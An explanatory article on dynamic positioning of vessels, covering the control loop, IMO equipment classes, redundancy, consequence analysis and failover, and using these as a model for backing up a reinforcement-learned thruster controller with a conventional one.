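# Dynamic positioning redundancy classes as a model for backing up a learned AI controller with a conventional one

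## What is dynamic positioning, and why compare it with a backed-up AI controller?

Dynamic positioning (DP) automatically controls a vessel's position and heading using only thrusters, without anchors or mooring lines. The US Coast Guard's *Introduction to Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2019) dates the first systems to the 1960s. Drilling units, construction ships, floating hotels, supply vessels and diving support vessels now rely on DP to hold position. On diving support vessels, the people most exposed to a fault are the divers under water.

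A diving support vessel stays in position above divers who work on the seabed from a bell, a pressurised chamber that hangs below the ship. Each diver trails an umbilical, a bundle of hoses and cables that carries breathing gas, hot water for the suit and a voice line. If the ship moves away, it pulls the bell and the umbilicals with it.

This happened to the diving vessel *Bibby Topaz*. According to *Serious DP diving incident* (2013), a safety notice from the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), two divers were 90 metres down inside a drilling template (a steel frame on the seabed) when the ship's DP control failed. As they headed for the diving bell, one diver's umbilical snagged on the frame, and the drifting ship pulled on it until it broke, cutting off his gas, heat and communications. Maritime Professional's *Bibby Offshore Provides Lifeline to O&G Industry* identifies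 him as Chris Lemons. He switched to his emergency gas and climbed onto the roof of the template. He was unconscious by the time the crew had brought the ship back and the other diver could reach him, but he survived. The ship ended its drift 240 metres off position according to IMCA, or 190 metres according to Maritime Professional.

A vessel that loses position can endanger a diver even without severing his umbilical. IMCA's *Loss of position of DP DSV* (2004) describes an earlier case in which a diving vessel moved rapidly 107 metres off site. The diver outside the bell could not get back against the pull, and his colleague could not haul him in. By the time the diver reached the bell, he had carbon dioxide poisoning from overbreathing in his helmet.

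### One pass of the control loop

A ship can move in six ways, and a DP system controls three of them: surge (forward and aft), sway (sideways) and yaw (turning). It doesn't control roll, pitch or heave, but it measures them, because an antenna on a mast swings when the ship rolls and the computer has to subtract that swing from the position reading.

Suppose a current starts to push the diving vessel east. The position references detect the movement. A position reference is any system that measures where the vessel is, such as satellite navigation, underwater acoustics, a laser aimed at a nearby platform, or a taut wire running down to a weight. Gyrocompasses measure the vessel's heading, and wind sensors measure the wind's speed and direction.

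None of these instruments measures the force of the current, so the computer has to infer it. That is the job of the estimator, usually a Kalman filter, an algorithm that alternates between predicting and correcting. Its predictions come from a mathematical model of the ship. Martinsen, Lekkas and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Tracking Control of USVs in Varying Operational Conditions*, give the standard form:

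M·dν/dt + C(ν)·ν + D(ν)·ν = τ(thrusters) + τ(environment)

Here ν is the ship's velocity in surge, sway and yaw, M is its inertia, C is the Coriolis effects from turning, and D is the drag of the water. The right-hand side holds the forces from the thrusters and the environment. The computer uses the thrust it ordered to predict where the ship will be a moment later. It then compares the prediction with the measurement and corrects its estimates by part of the difference. If the ship is repeatedly east of the predicted position, the computer increases its estimate of the eastward environmental force until the prediction matches the measurement. It can calculate the wind force directly from the wind sensor's readings and the ship's exposed area. It records the remaining environmental force as current, whether or not current is the real cause. The estimator also filters out the back-and-forth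 motion from individual waves, because countering it would only wear out the thrusters.

Next comes the feedback controller. The common type is a PID controller, and for an error e (desired position minus estimated position) its rule fits on one line:

force = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term produces a stronger push the further the ship is from its target. The middle term adds up past error, so its push keeps growing while any offset remains and eventually cancels a steady current. The last term damps the motion so that the ship does not overshoot. Engineers choose the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd. The controller's output is a forward force, a sideways force and a turning moment.

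Thrust allocation converts those three numbers into commands for individual thrusters. *Symbolic Control for Autonomous Docking of Marine Surface Vessels* (2025) describes a vessel that uses the same chain for docking. Its allocation step has to set five quantities: the force of three thrusters and the angle of the two that can swivel. With five unknowns and only three requirements, many combinations would work. According to the master's thesis *Dynamic Positioning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the software usually picks one with a pseudoinverse matrix (in effect, the combination with the least total effort) or by solving an optimisation problem. After the thrusters move the ship, the loop repeats with new measurements.

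The DP operator, a trained watch officer, oversees the system, enters the desired position and heading, and monitors the weather, power supply and thrusters. The operator can also take over by hand, which is how the *Bibby Topaz* got back to its diver. But people also cause faults. *Vessel loss of position while diving in close proximity* (2021), from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, describes a ship that lost its automatic fore-and-aft control because something, probably a notepad left on the console, had switched off the "surge" button. The ship drifted more than 40 metres, and the first person to notice was a diver whose umbilical was going taut.

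### Drift-off and drive-off

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, defines loss of position in its *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017). A vessel has lost position when it is outside the limits set for the job in progress. Being five metres off position may therefore be harmless in one operation and count as a loss of position in another.

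A ship can lose position in two ways. In a drift-off, it has too little thrust or none, and wind and current carry it away. In a drive-off, it has thrust in the wrong direction, which pushes it off station. The *Bibby Topaz* drifted off. Its thrusters worked, but when the control computers lost contact with them, the command signals fell to zero, as designed. A bad command from an AI controller would look more like a drive-off, because the machinery would be working but acting on a wrong command.

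### A learned controller with a conventional one beside it

A neural network can replace the PID controller in this loop. It is then a learned controller, meaning that its behaviour comes from training, whereas a conventional controller's comes from explicit equations. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the network issues commands in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for small errors and modest effort, and is adjusted to increase that reward. The conventional controller keeps running as a backup, and a monitor decides which of the two controls the thrusters.

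*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) surveys arrangements of this kind, including the well-known Simplex architecture. The untrusted party can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and such a system rolled the diving F-16 level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

One reason to include a neural network in the control loop is performance. In *Knowledge-Distilled End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Smooth 6-DOF Thrust Control*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to hold an eight-thruster underwater robot in place in a changing current. Its steady position error was 43% of a PID design's and its settling time was 11%, while its energy use was nearly the same, at 94%. However, both the robot and the water were simulated.

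The other reason is that ships are hard to model. Every conventional method that relies on the equation above needs values for M, C and D, which are difficult to measure and change with speed and load. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when these values are wrong. Their conventional controller used model predictive control, meaning it planned the next three seconds using a model of the boat, acted, and then planned again. In simulation, they moved the boat's centre of mass sideways by up to 12.5 centimetres and sent it to 399 targets at each setting. The learned controller reached nearly all the targets at every setting, while the conventional controller's success rate fell sharply as the shift increased. The comparison was not quite even, because the learned controller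 had trained with shifts of up to 10 centimetres, while the conventional controller's model did not allow for any shift.

The fairest comparison of learned and conventional controllers is probably in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026). They trained one network to infer how a boat handles from its recent commands and movements, then used it on two real boats, of 22 and 5 kilograms, without adjusting it for either. Both boats strayed an average of 4.0 centimetres from a set course, compared with 4.6 and 4.1 under model predictive controllers tuned to each boat. In simulation, where the conventional controller had an exact model of the boat, its average error was 0.33 centimetres, against 0.84 for the learned controller. The learned controller therefore seems to have an advantage when the model is inaccurate,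 as it always is to some degree on real water.

Researchers have tried learned control on DP itself. In *Dynamic Positioning using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Øvereng and colleagues (2021) used a single network for both feedback control and thrust allocation, and tested it at sea on a scale model. It held position well on little energy, although Wen and colleagues point out that it still oscillated and overshot in a constant current. Martinsen and colleagues ran their own learning controller on a three-metre model ship through a standard DP test, a five-metre box with a stop at each corner, and it did well. These tests all used small craft, which are very different from a ship with divers working beneath it.

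Such a controller is hard to trust on its own. A PID controller has three gains per axis and engineers have decades of experience checking it, whereas a neural network may have many thousands of adjustable numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Hobbs and colleagues write that the complexity of these networks often rules out rigorous safety guarantees. The target in commercial aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Martinsen and colleagues, two of whom worked for the ship certification company DNV GL, admitted in 2020 that nobody yet knew what evidence would be enough to approve a controller like theirs. Their controller also kept learning at sea, so a certificate for one version would be weak evidence that a later version was safe.

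The backup is meant to avoid this problem. If the monitor and the conventional controller can keep the vessel safe whatever the network does, engineers need to verify only those two, and they can retrain the network without repeating the verification. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the backup should add to confidence in the primary controller, not make up for a lack of it.

### Copies, different designs and shared causes

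DP engineers have long built backup systems, and their vocabulary is useful here. The IMO defines redundancy as the ability to maintain or restore a function after a single failure, such as one generator stopping. On the higher grades of DP vessel, a single careless act, like the one with the notepad, also counts as a single failure if it is reasonably likely.

The simplest way to get redundancy is to install identical copies. A ship with three identical gyrocompasses can lose one and steer by the other two. Copies protect well against wear and random faults, which rarely disable all three at once, but they don't protect against a design flaw, because every copy has it.

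Redundancy by different designs covers that gap. The IMO wants a ship's position references to work on different principles because a single condition can disable every reference of one type. Fog, for example, can stop every laser on board from working without affecting satellite navigation. But two different instruments will never agree exactly, so somebody has to decide how much disagreement to allow.

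Both approaches are vulnerable to common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. A standard example is a fire in a room that houses both control computers. A common-cause failure also occurred on the *Bibby Topaz*, whose DP system had more than one control computer and was of a grade that should survive any single fault in active equipment. The computers reached the thrusters and sensors through a shared data line, and when that line jammed, all the computers lost contact with that equipment. In 2013, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, alerted the industry to this weakness in *Warning to offshore industry on blocking of data communications*.

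A backup also has to be ready in time. A spare computer in a locker provides some redundancy, but somebody must start it, and its estimator must then calculate the sea current from scratch while the ship is already moving. A hot standby runs all the time on live data, keeps its own estimate of the forces on the ship, and can take control at once. In the AI arrangement, the conventional controller would be the hot standby.

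So far the two systems match well, with a main controller, a hot standby of a different design, and a rule for switching. The IMO's definition of "failure" is harder to apply to a learned controller. It covers an occurrence that causes a loss of function, or a deterioration serious enough to reduce safety significantly. A network trained only on slowly changing currents, like the simulated ones in Wen and colleagues, could command thrust in the wrong direction when the tidal current changes quickly, even with divers below the vessel. The hardware would be sound and the software would be running as it did on delivery. Nothing would have deteriorated, because the network would have given the same wrong answer on its first day, and so would a second copy in hot standby.

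The IMO wrote the DP rules for parts that break. Do they suit a controller that works as built and is still wrong?

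## What do the three equipment classes require?

The IMO's DP rules are in two short circulars, and neither is law. *Guidelines for Vessels with Dynamic Positioning Systems* (MSC/Circ.645, 1994) covers ships built from 1 July 1994. In June 2017 the IMO approved a revised version, MSC.1/Circ.1580, for ships built from 9 June 2017. A ship built in 2005 can still follow the 1994 text for its design, but the IMO recommends the 2017 chapter on operations for DP ships of any age.

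The IMO only "invites" governments to apply the circulars, and nearly every requirement in them uses the word "should". Classification societies, the private bodies that inspect and certify ships, have made the circulars compulsory in practice by writing them into their own rules, which a ship must meet to get a DP grade. The American society ABS (2024), for example, added the 2017 requirements to its DP guide in the March 2021 edition.

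The operator and the customer are supposed to agree on the class for each job, based on a risk analysis of what would happen if the ship lost position. If they don't, the flag state or the coastal state can decide. A class 3 ship may also do class 2 and class 1 work.

The IMO's 1994 circular let a flag state exempt a ship with novel features from any rule that might hold back research into them, as long as the flag state judged the ship safe enough for its work. The 2017 version still allows such exemptions, which the flag state should list on the ship's DP certificate. The first learned controller on a class 2 ship might well enter service under one of these exemptions.

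### M 103 and the other industry guidance

IMCA's much longer handbook, M 103, first came out in 1991, three years before the IMO's first circular. IMCA's *Guidelines for The Design and Operation of Dynamically Positioned Vessels* (2019) updated it to match the 2017 circular. The handbook explains how to design and run a fault-tolerant ship, and has an appendix for each of 18 kinds of vessel, from diving ships to dredgers.

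IMCA is rewriting M 103. Parts of it date from the 1990s, and some of the design guidance conflicts with the operational guidance. IMCA's Marine DP Committee aimed to finish a final draft by the end of March 2026 (*Minutes of a meeting of Marine DP Committee*, 2025). By February 2026, the draft had shrunk from over 200 pages to about 120 (*Minutes of a meeting of Marine DP Committee*, 2026). The committee agreed to divide it into Part A on design and Part B on operations, and the plan was to keep the old title because contracts refer to it.

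The new edition of M 103 does not seem to have come out yet. IMCA's *Guidance Document Register* (2026), from early March, does not list it among recent guidance. IMCA's web page *Dynamic positioning* did not list it in May either, although it included newer guides to fire risks and DP drills. The latest edition is probably still Rev. 5.2 of April 2024, the last one in the version history for IMCA's *Guidelines for the design and operation of dynamically positioned vessels* (2024).

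The Marine Technology Society (MTS), a professional society, concentrates more on how crews should use a DP ship. Its main text, *DP Operations Guidance* (2010), has separate volumes for different kinds of vessel. In July 2025 MTS, IMCA and an oil companies' forum jointly published JDP01, a guide to proving that a ship tolerates any single fault. IMCA (2025) presented it as a move away from "tick-box" compliance, implying that some people had been applying the rules that way. According to IMCA's *Marine DP Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), the new M 103 will refer to JDP01, with caveats about how far it applies to existing ships.

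### The classes side by side

The IMO defines each class by the failures a ship should survive without losing position, and the equipment requirements mostly follow from that. The table uses the 2017 circular.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single failures to survive** | None | Any active part, such as a generator, thruster, switchboard or network; also pipes, cables and other static parts if they lack proven protection or if their failure would affect position at once | Everything in class 2, plus any static part, plus everything in one watertight compartment or fire zone |
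| **DP computers** | One | At least two | At least two, plus a separate backup system |
| **Battery-backed supplies for the control system** | One, lasting 30 minutes | Two, lasting 30 minutes each | Three, lasting 30 minutes each |
| **Position references** | At least two | At least three | At least three, one with a direct connection to the backup |
| **Heading, motion and wind sensors** | No redundancy required | Three of each that the DP system depends on | As class 2, with one of each connected directly to the backup |
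| **Power system** | No redundancy required | Two or more sections, which may run joined together | Two or more sections in separate rooms, which normally run apart |
| **Fire and flood separation** | No specific requirement | Layout of pipes and cables takes account of fire and damage | Fire-resistant walls between redundant equipment, also watertight between power systems below the waterline |

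A class 1 ship can lose position after a single fault and still comply with its class. That is acceptable for work where a drifting ship does little harm, but crews need to know this can happen. IMCA did not publish dedicated guidance for operating these ships until February 2025 (IMCA, 2025).

Class 2 covers breakdowns of active parts. The *Bibby Topaz* was built to this standard but lost position because its computers shared a data line. The IMO's 1994 list of active parts included generators, thrusters, switchboards and remote-controlled valves. The IMO added communication networks in 2017, after that accident. The 1994 list was not meant to be complete, so network faults arguably already counted, but a designer could overlook them more easily than faults in the listed parts.

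Class 3 also covers the loss of a whole room. On a class 2 ship, both control computers can stand side by side, where one fire may destroy them both. A class 3 ship needs its backup computer behind an A-60 division, a steel wall or deck with enough insulation to hold back a fire for an hour. Cables for redundant equipment should also take different routes through the ship, so that a fire in one cable duct doesn't cut off both computers.

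The batteries power the control system, not the thrusters. They keep the computers, sensors and position references running during a blackout, so that the computers still have the ship's position when the generators return. For classes 2 and 3, the supplies for the main control system should also charge from different power systems. That rule evidently still causes trouble. In February 2026 IMCA's committee discussed trials of a class 3 ship on which both of the DP system's battery-backed supplies charged from the same half of the power plant, a problem that counting the supplies would not have revealed.

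### Different references, but not different computers

If one of three position references disagrees with the other two, it is probably wrong. The computer can't tell which is wrong when it has only two references and they disagree. But a majority is only useful if its members don't share a weakness, so the IMO says that references should work on different principles and not all be of one type.

A ship can meet the requirement for more than one type of reference with two satellite receivers and one acoustic system. But if somebody transmits false satellite signals, both receivers may report the same wrong position and outvote the correct acoustic system. A ship with satellite, acoustic and laser references would be safer in this respect, because no two of them depend on the same signal.

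The IMO does not require a second computer to run a different program in either its 1994 or its 2017 circular. In 1994 it asked for at least two "independent" computer systems in classes 2 and 3. In 2017 it dropped that word and asked that the ship keep position automatically after any single failure. In both versions, shared facilities such as self-checking routines and data links should not be able to bring down more than one computer. For software quality, the IMO asks only for compliance with a recognised international standard.

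Redundant DP computers probably do normally run the same software, though neither the circulars nor IMCA's guidance settles the point. One manufacturer usually supplies the main system as a unit. Two copies of one program, given the same inputs, should also produce nearly the same output, so engineers can treat a difference between the computers as a sign of a fault. However, a mistake in the program will be present in every computer that runs it.

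A learned controller with a conventional backup would therefore go further than the IMO requires, because it would extend to controllers the diversity that the IMO expects of position references. But the two computers would no longer be expected to agree, so comparing them would be harder.

A separate rule limits what a broken thruster can do. In 1994 the IMO said that a failure should not make a thruster turn or run up to full power. Under the stricter 2017 wording, a failure should not increase the thrust or change its direction. A thruster with no command signal should therefore stop producing thrust. The rule prevents many drive-offs, but not those in which a working thruster carries out a bad command.

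### Splitting the power plant

Most DP ships have electric thrusters. Diesel generators feed a switchboard, a large cabinet of conductors and circuit breakers, and the switchboard feeds the thrusters. If all the generators and thrusters are connected to one switchboard, a short circuit there can black out the ship.

Ships of classes 2 and 3 can divide their electrical plant into two or more sections, each with its own generators and thrusters. The switch between two sections is called a bus-tie breaker. When it is closed, the sections form one electrical system and share the load. Opening it separates them, so a short circuit on one side leaves the other running.

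On a class 2 ship, the crew may run with the breaker closed if it opens automatically when a fault could spread. On a class 3 ship, the breaker should normally stay open, although the IMO allows it to be closed if this is equally reliable. In both classes, the power that remains after the worst-case failure should be enough to hold position.

Fuel is the main reason to close the breaker. With open breakers, each section needs its own running generators, even in calm weather, when the load is low and diesels burn fuel inefficiently. In DNV's *Promoting more robust DP power systems with closed bus-ties*, Steven Cargill, the society's technical authority for DP, estimates that running fewer generators saves some ships hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in maintenance, on top of significant fuel savings.

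A closed breaker can let a fault spread from one side to the other. A short circuit on one side lowers the voltage on both until a breaker cuts it off, and equipment on the healthy side may switch itself off in the meantime. Indian Register of Shipping's *Guidelines on Dynamic Positioning Systems with Closed Bus-Ties* (2025) therefore covers both the breaker and "ride-through", the ability of healthy equipment to keep working through such a disturbance.

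Cargill argues that open breakers are not perfect either. Partial blackouts can be more frequent with them, and total blackouts have happened too, sometimes because standby equipment did not perform to specification. In DNV's experience, modern closed systems can be more robust day to day, but that experience is limited because few class 3 ships use them so far. Of the 227 station-keeping events reported in IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025), 192 occurred with open breakers and 27 with closed ones. These counts don't show which arrangement is safer, because we don't know how many hours ships spent in each.

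DNV's qualifiers for ships with closed bus-ties (CB, CBS and CBT) require automatic recovery from a blackout, among other conditions. DNV's 2026 *Clarifications on blackout recovery requirements for DP notation closed bus-ties qualifiers* specifies that the system must restore each switchboard section separately and that the DP computer must receive "ready" signals from the recovered thrusters within 45 seconds. An operator may then enable the thrusters by hand.

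On shuttle tankers, the main propeller often runs directly off a very large two-stroke engine. The clarification allows such an engine to take longer and need some manual steps, but it has to be ready as soon as possible. DNV also permits exceptions for at most one bow thruster and one stern thruster, if their switchboard section has no power source of its own or has only batteries. Crews have to test the recovery times and record them in the ship's procedures. DNV planned to finish the full revision of its closed bus-tie practice in October 2026.

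If a 10,000-tonne ship loses its thrusters for 45 seconds while wind and current push it with a steady 200 kilonewtons (kN), it drifts about 20 metres, ignoring the resistance of the water. Recovery limits the damage from a blackout, but a class 2 or class 3 ship is not supposed to black out completely after a single fault.

### Finding the worst single failure

Designers first set the worst-case failure design intent, which is the minimum capability that should remain after the worst single fault. They usually express it as how many thrusters and generators may stop together. For a ship with six thrusters in two equal groups, the intent might be that no single fault stops more than three thrusters.

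The worst-case failure is the most severe one the analysts actually find. Suppose all six thrusters in this example need cooling water, and one valve controls the water to four of them. The designer intended that a failure would stop three thrusters at most, but a fault in that valve stops four. Either somebody changes the pipework or the ship has to work within a lower limit.

Analysts find such faults through a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the IMO requires for classes 2 and 3. They list the ways each component, such as a generator, pump, computer, valve or cable, can fail, and trace how each failure would affect the ship's position. To help with this, IMCA published M 247, a guide to DP components and how they can fail. OE Digital's *New Guidance on DP Systems* describes the guide as support for both FMEAs and annual trials.

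An FMEA is a paper analysis, so the crew and specialists test it by causing real failures. They trip a generator, disconnect a network cable or cut power to a computer, and check that the ship responds as predicted. A surveyor witnesses the main tests. These proving trials are part of the first survey, and a complete test follows at least every five years. In between, an annual survey repeats the important tests, and further surveys follow accidents, repairs of defects and significant alterations. After a survey, nobody should significantly change the DP system without the flag state's approval, except to replace a part with one of the same kind.

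The trials depend on honest records. One of the IMCA committee's listed objectives for 2026 is "eradicating" bad actors in digital trials evidence, so some of its members evidently think some of the evidence is untrustworthy. The committee has also proposed a conference session on whether the FMEA process needs "fresh eyes".

Some faults, which the IMO calls hidden failures, don't show until the crew needs the equipment. For example, a breaker that has rusted shut causes no trouble until it has to open. Programmable controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and switchgear, can have a similar weakness. In December 2025, IMCA's committee decided to reissue an old warning that these controllers can change mode after a blackout, with new advice on the risk of battery and memory loss. A controller with a flat internal battery might run normally for years and then restart without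 its settings.

Since 2017, the IMO has asked for monitoring for hidden failures on every device where the FMEA shows that such a failure would remove redundancy. The 1994 functional requirements contain no such rule. Classes 2 and 3 also need an alarm if a computer fails or is not ready to take control. The IMO's definition of a hidden failure includes a lack of capacity or performance. On that reading, a backup controller that runs without error but is too weak for the current weather has a hidden failure.

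The analysis must also include the careless acts that count as single faults in classes 2 and 3. No such act at the operator's panel should cause a loss of position, so on many consoles the operator must press an important button twice. The rule covers only one mistake at a time, but an operator who misunderstands the situation may make several in a row.

### Consequence analysis, with numbers

An FMEA identifies the worst-case failure in advance, but the effect of that failure depends on the weather. Losing half the thrusters hardly matters on a calm day, but the remaining half may not be enough to hold position in a strong wind. Ships of classes 2 and 3 therefore run consequence analysis, software that continuously checks whether the ship would stay in position if the worst-case failure happened now.

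Take a ship with six thrusters that can each produce 500 kN, in two groups of three. The worst-case failure stops one group:

thrust before the failure = 6 × 500 kN = 3,000 kN

thrust after the failure = 3 × 500 kN = 1,500 kN

If the ship needs 1,300 kN to hold against wind and current, the check passes with 200 kN to spare. If the wind picks up and the demand reaches 1,700 kN, the alarm sounds because the ship would drift off if one group stopped. The ship has lost its redundancy, even though nothing has broken and it is holding position on only 57% of its thrust.

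With two equal groups, a ship can use only half its thrust before the alarm sounds. If the same six thrusters were in three independent groups of two, the worst-case failure would leave 2,000 kN, and a demand of 1,700 kN would not set off the alarm. Owners can therefore use more of the same thrusters' capacity by dividing them into more groups, although each group needs its own power and auxiliary equipment.

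The IMO requires the remaining thrusters to produce the same turning moment as before, as well as the same force. Suppose the ship has to push straight sideways, and the surviving group has two thrusters at the bow and one at the stern, each 40 metres from the middle and able to produce 500 kN. If all three push at full power, the bow swings round. To keep the heading steady, the two bow thrusters together can push no harder than the one at the stern, so the usable sideways force is 500 + 500 = 1,000 kN. A demand of 1,300 kN therefore fails the check, although the three thrusters can produce 1,500 kN in total.

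The software also has to allow for thrusters that disturb the water around each other. If this reduces each thruster's force by a tenth, the original 1,500 kN falls to 1,350 kN, which is only just enough to meet the demand of 1,300 kN. Batteries can count towards the remaining power if the ship can measure their energy reliably.

The calculation checks whether the surviving machinery could hold the ship in position, and it assumes that the control system will give sensible commands. That assumption matters for a learned controller because a neural network can drive the ship off position without reducing the available thrust. The calculation would show a healthy margin both before and during the drive-off.

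### When to stop work

An alarm from consequence analysis is a reason to end the operation, because the IMO says class 2 and class 3 work should stop when the ship could no longer hold position after the relevant single failure. The crew should also allow for worsening weather and the time needed to stop work.

The IMO defines the time to safely terminate as the time the crew needs in an emergency to cease operations safely. It varies widely between jobs. A supply ship next to a platform may only have to disconnect a hose and move away, but a diving ship first has to get its divers back to the bell, and they may be deep inside a steel structure when the alarm sounds. In M 103, IMCA defines a safe situation as one where the work has stopped, or could stop immediately, without serious consequences from a loss of position.

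For jobs that take a long time to stop, the consequence analysis should also simulate the thrust and power that would remain after the worst-case failure under the expected conditions. The ship that needs 1,300 kN and would have 1,500 kN after the failure will lose its redundancy in two hours if demand is rising by 100 kN an hour. That is enough time for a job that takes 30 minutes to stop. If the job takes three hours to stop, the crew should have started stopping it an hour ago, even though the simple check still passes.

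Before a job, crews prepare activity-specific operating guidelines (ASOG), which set limits for the weather, the equipment and the operation at that location. On a drilling ship, these may be called well-specific operating guidelines. They are commonly a colour-coded table in which green means normal work, yellow means prepare to stop and red means stop now. On a diving ship, the loss of one of three position references might be a yellow condition. The ship is still in place, but another failure could leave the computer with only one reference. The crew has agreed on the response beforehand, so the operator doesn't have to argue with a customer about whether the loss is serious.

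The guidelines go together with a choice of how to set up the ship. In critical activity mode, the crew uses the most fault-tolerant arrangement, typically with the power sections separated and extra generators running. In task appropriate mode, the crew accepts less protection because a loss of position would do less harm. The Marine Technology Society's guidance for construction vessels explains when each mode is suitable. A later revision adds that a ship's DP manual should have a strategy for turning a drive-off into a drift-off. The obvious way to do this is to stop the thrusters that are pushing the ship the wrong way. The ship will still leave its position, but more slowly, with only wind and current carrying it.

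The time needed to stop work safely also determines how much a standby has to do. Redundant equipment should have enough capacity to continue the DP operation until the crew can stop. It doesn't have to finish the job or match the main system's everyday economy or precision. For example, a diving ship that has lost half its thrusters needs to hold position only until the divers are back in the bell.

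## How does a standby system take control on a DP ship?

If the controller in command fails, a DP ship has up to four ways to replace it. The first two keep the ship in place automatically, and the last two require the operator to do so by hand.

| Fallback | What triggers it | What it shares with the systems above it | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second main computer** | Software, after it detects a failure | Sensors, position references, networks and often the room | Everything the first computer could do |
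| **Class 3 backup** | A person, at the backup itself | Thrusters and the changeover device | Hold position and heading automatically |
| **Independent joystick** | A person | Thrusters and the mode selector | Hold heading automatically while the operator controls position |
| **Manual levers** | A person | Thrusters and their local controls | Set each thruster separately |

Operators can skip steps and sometimes leave automatic control when they shouldn't. IMCA (2018) describes a ship that lost a thruster near a platform and held position, as designed. The operator then switched out of automatic DP to leave the 500-metre safety zone, and the ship hit the platform. It could have moved away safely under DP. The ship's manual had no guidance on what to do after a major failure or how changing mode would affect position keeping.

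### Between the main computers

In a system with two main computers, one commands the thrusters and the other is a hot standby. According to IMCA, command passes to the standby when the system detects a critical fault. The IMO requires this transfer to be automatic and smooth, so it doesn't depend on the operator noticing the fault. Kongsberg's *Dual Redundant Dynamic Positioning System* works this way.

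Three computers can outvote a faulty one, as three position references can. In Kongsberg Maritime's *Triple Redundant Dynamic Positioning System*, all three computers run at once and compare their sensor data. Each calculates a thruster command, and the system uses the median. If the commands are 300, 305 and 900 kN, the thruster gets 305 kN. If one computer fails, the other two continue as a dual system.

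Automatic transfer can fail. IMCA's *Operating outside DP equipment class 2 requirements* (2019) describes an incident in which an operator station froze and control did not change over. The crew had completed their checklists without confirming that the standby station was available. Investigators attributed the failure to a faulty input/output controller, but IMCA's committee found the investigation inconclusive. It noted that none of the controllers was receiving a heading from the gyrocompass at the time, and that a system is unlikely to change over to a controller that also lacks a heading. The committee wanted crews to test the changeover each time they arrive at a work site.

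### The class 3 backup

A class 3 ship has a backup control system in a fire-separated room in case it loses the main control room. Paragraph 3.4.2.6 of the IMO's 2017 circular requires the backup to receive continuous data from at least one set of sensors, a position reference and the thrusters. The thruster feedback lets the backup compare what the thrusters are doing with how the ship is moving, even while another computer controls them.

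An operator switches to the backup by hand, using a control on the backup computer. A failure of the main system must not affect the switch. If the switch worked by asking the main computer to release the thrusters, a frozen main computer would never process the request, and the ship would drift despite having a working backup.

Manual switching also prevents false transfers. An automatic switch would need a device to detect that the main system had failed. A fire could destroy that device if it were in the main control room, and anywhere else it would be another part that could malfunction and switch controllers needlessly during a dive. IMCA warns designers that no single fault in the selector should unexpectedly transfer a class 3 ship to its backup, and suggests a separate digital link from the selector to each thruster's control station.

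The disadvantage is the delay while somebody notices the failure, decides that the main system is beyond recovery and gets to the backup. In the meantime, the thrusters may hold their last setting or stop, and IMCA counts both as fail-safe. If they stop, the 10,000-tonne ship in the earlier blackout example drifts about 20 metres in 45 seconds.

The crew must also have prepared the backup. Bambach (2018) writes in *Proper DP system configuration ensures redundancy concept succeeds* that operators of class 3 ships often have to configure the second station by hand before it can take over smoothly. A backup with power and live data could therefore still not be ready.

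The manual switch seems to conflict with another paragraph of the circular, under which redundant equipment should be available immediately "without needing manual intervention from the operators". The IMO probably accepts the exception because the two main computers already cover an ordinary computer fault automatically. The backup covers rarer events, such as a fire, which may give the crew some warning, although they would have none if a sudden fault disabled both main computers.

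The IMO also accepts a single changeover device between the main system and the backup, although a class 3 ship is supposed to have a duplicate of everything, because full redundancy of the control systems may not be possible. Two controllers cannot both command a thruster, so something has to select one, and adding a second selector would require a third device to choose between the selectors. The IMO requires that the connection not let a failure spread from one system to the other during DP operations. The Marine Technology Society's *DP Vessel Design Philosophy Guidelines* treat the related switch between DP, joystick and manual control as a critical item, and recommend making one supplier responsible for it.

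Once the backup is in control, the ship may have no automatic system left in reserve, because IMCA's minimum for the backup is a single controller. Some owners install two so that they don't lose working time when one breaks.

### The joystick and the levers

The operator pushes the independent joystick in the direction the ship should move, and the joystick system works out the thruster commands. The system must also hold the heading automatically so the ship doesn't swing while the operator concentrates on position. The IMO requires the joystick system to have a power supply independent of the DP control system's batteries and an alarm for joystick failure. The Marine Technology Society also advises against sending joystick commands over the DP networks. On a ship that follows this advice, a jammed DP network like the one on the *Bibby Topaz* would not disable the joystick.

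A joystick is much less precise than automatic DP, because the operator has to judge the drift and correct for it continuously. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin* (2021) describes a ship working beside a rig with a diver in the water. The weather was good, with about 11 knots of wind and 0.6 knots of current. The ship was using two satellite references, with an acoustic and a radar system on standby. At 08:09 it had no position reference online, so the master selected the joystick and the DP operator asked for the diver to return. Both satellite references were working again at 08:16, but the ship was still in joystick mode when it touched the rig at 08:20.

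IMCA recommends that designers consider giving the joystick operator an independent way to monitor position. Without one, a failure that disables automatic control may also remove the position information the operator needs to steer by hand.

The levers are the last resort. Each controls one thruster, so the operator has to combine the forces mentally and control the heading as well. But levers need very little equipment. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 02/23* (2023) describes a ship that was following a pipelaying vessel when DP lost all six thrusters, and the ship began to drift towards that vessel. After some time the crew got two thrusters working in manual control, enough to avoid a collision and reach a safe position.

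### Taking over without a jolt

Engineers call a smooth change of controller a bumpless transfer. For the ship to stay in place, the new controller has to start with roughly the right thrust, which depends on wind and current.

The wind force is available at once from the sensors, but the estimate of the current takes time to build up. The Marine Technology Society puts the natural response time of a model-based DP loop at 15 to 20 minutes. The crew can use a faster setting when currents change quickly, but misusing it can make the ship unstable. A standby that starts estimating the current only after a failure would therefore be too late.

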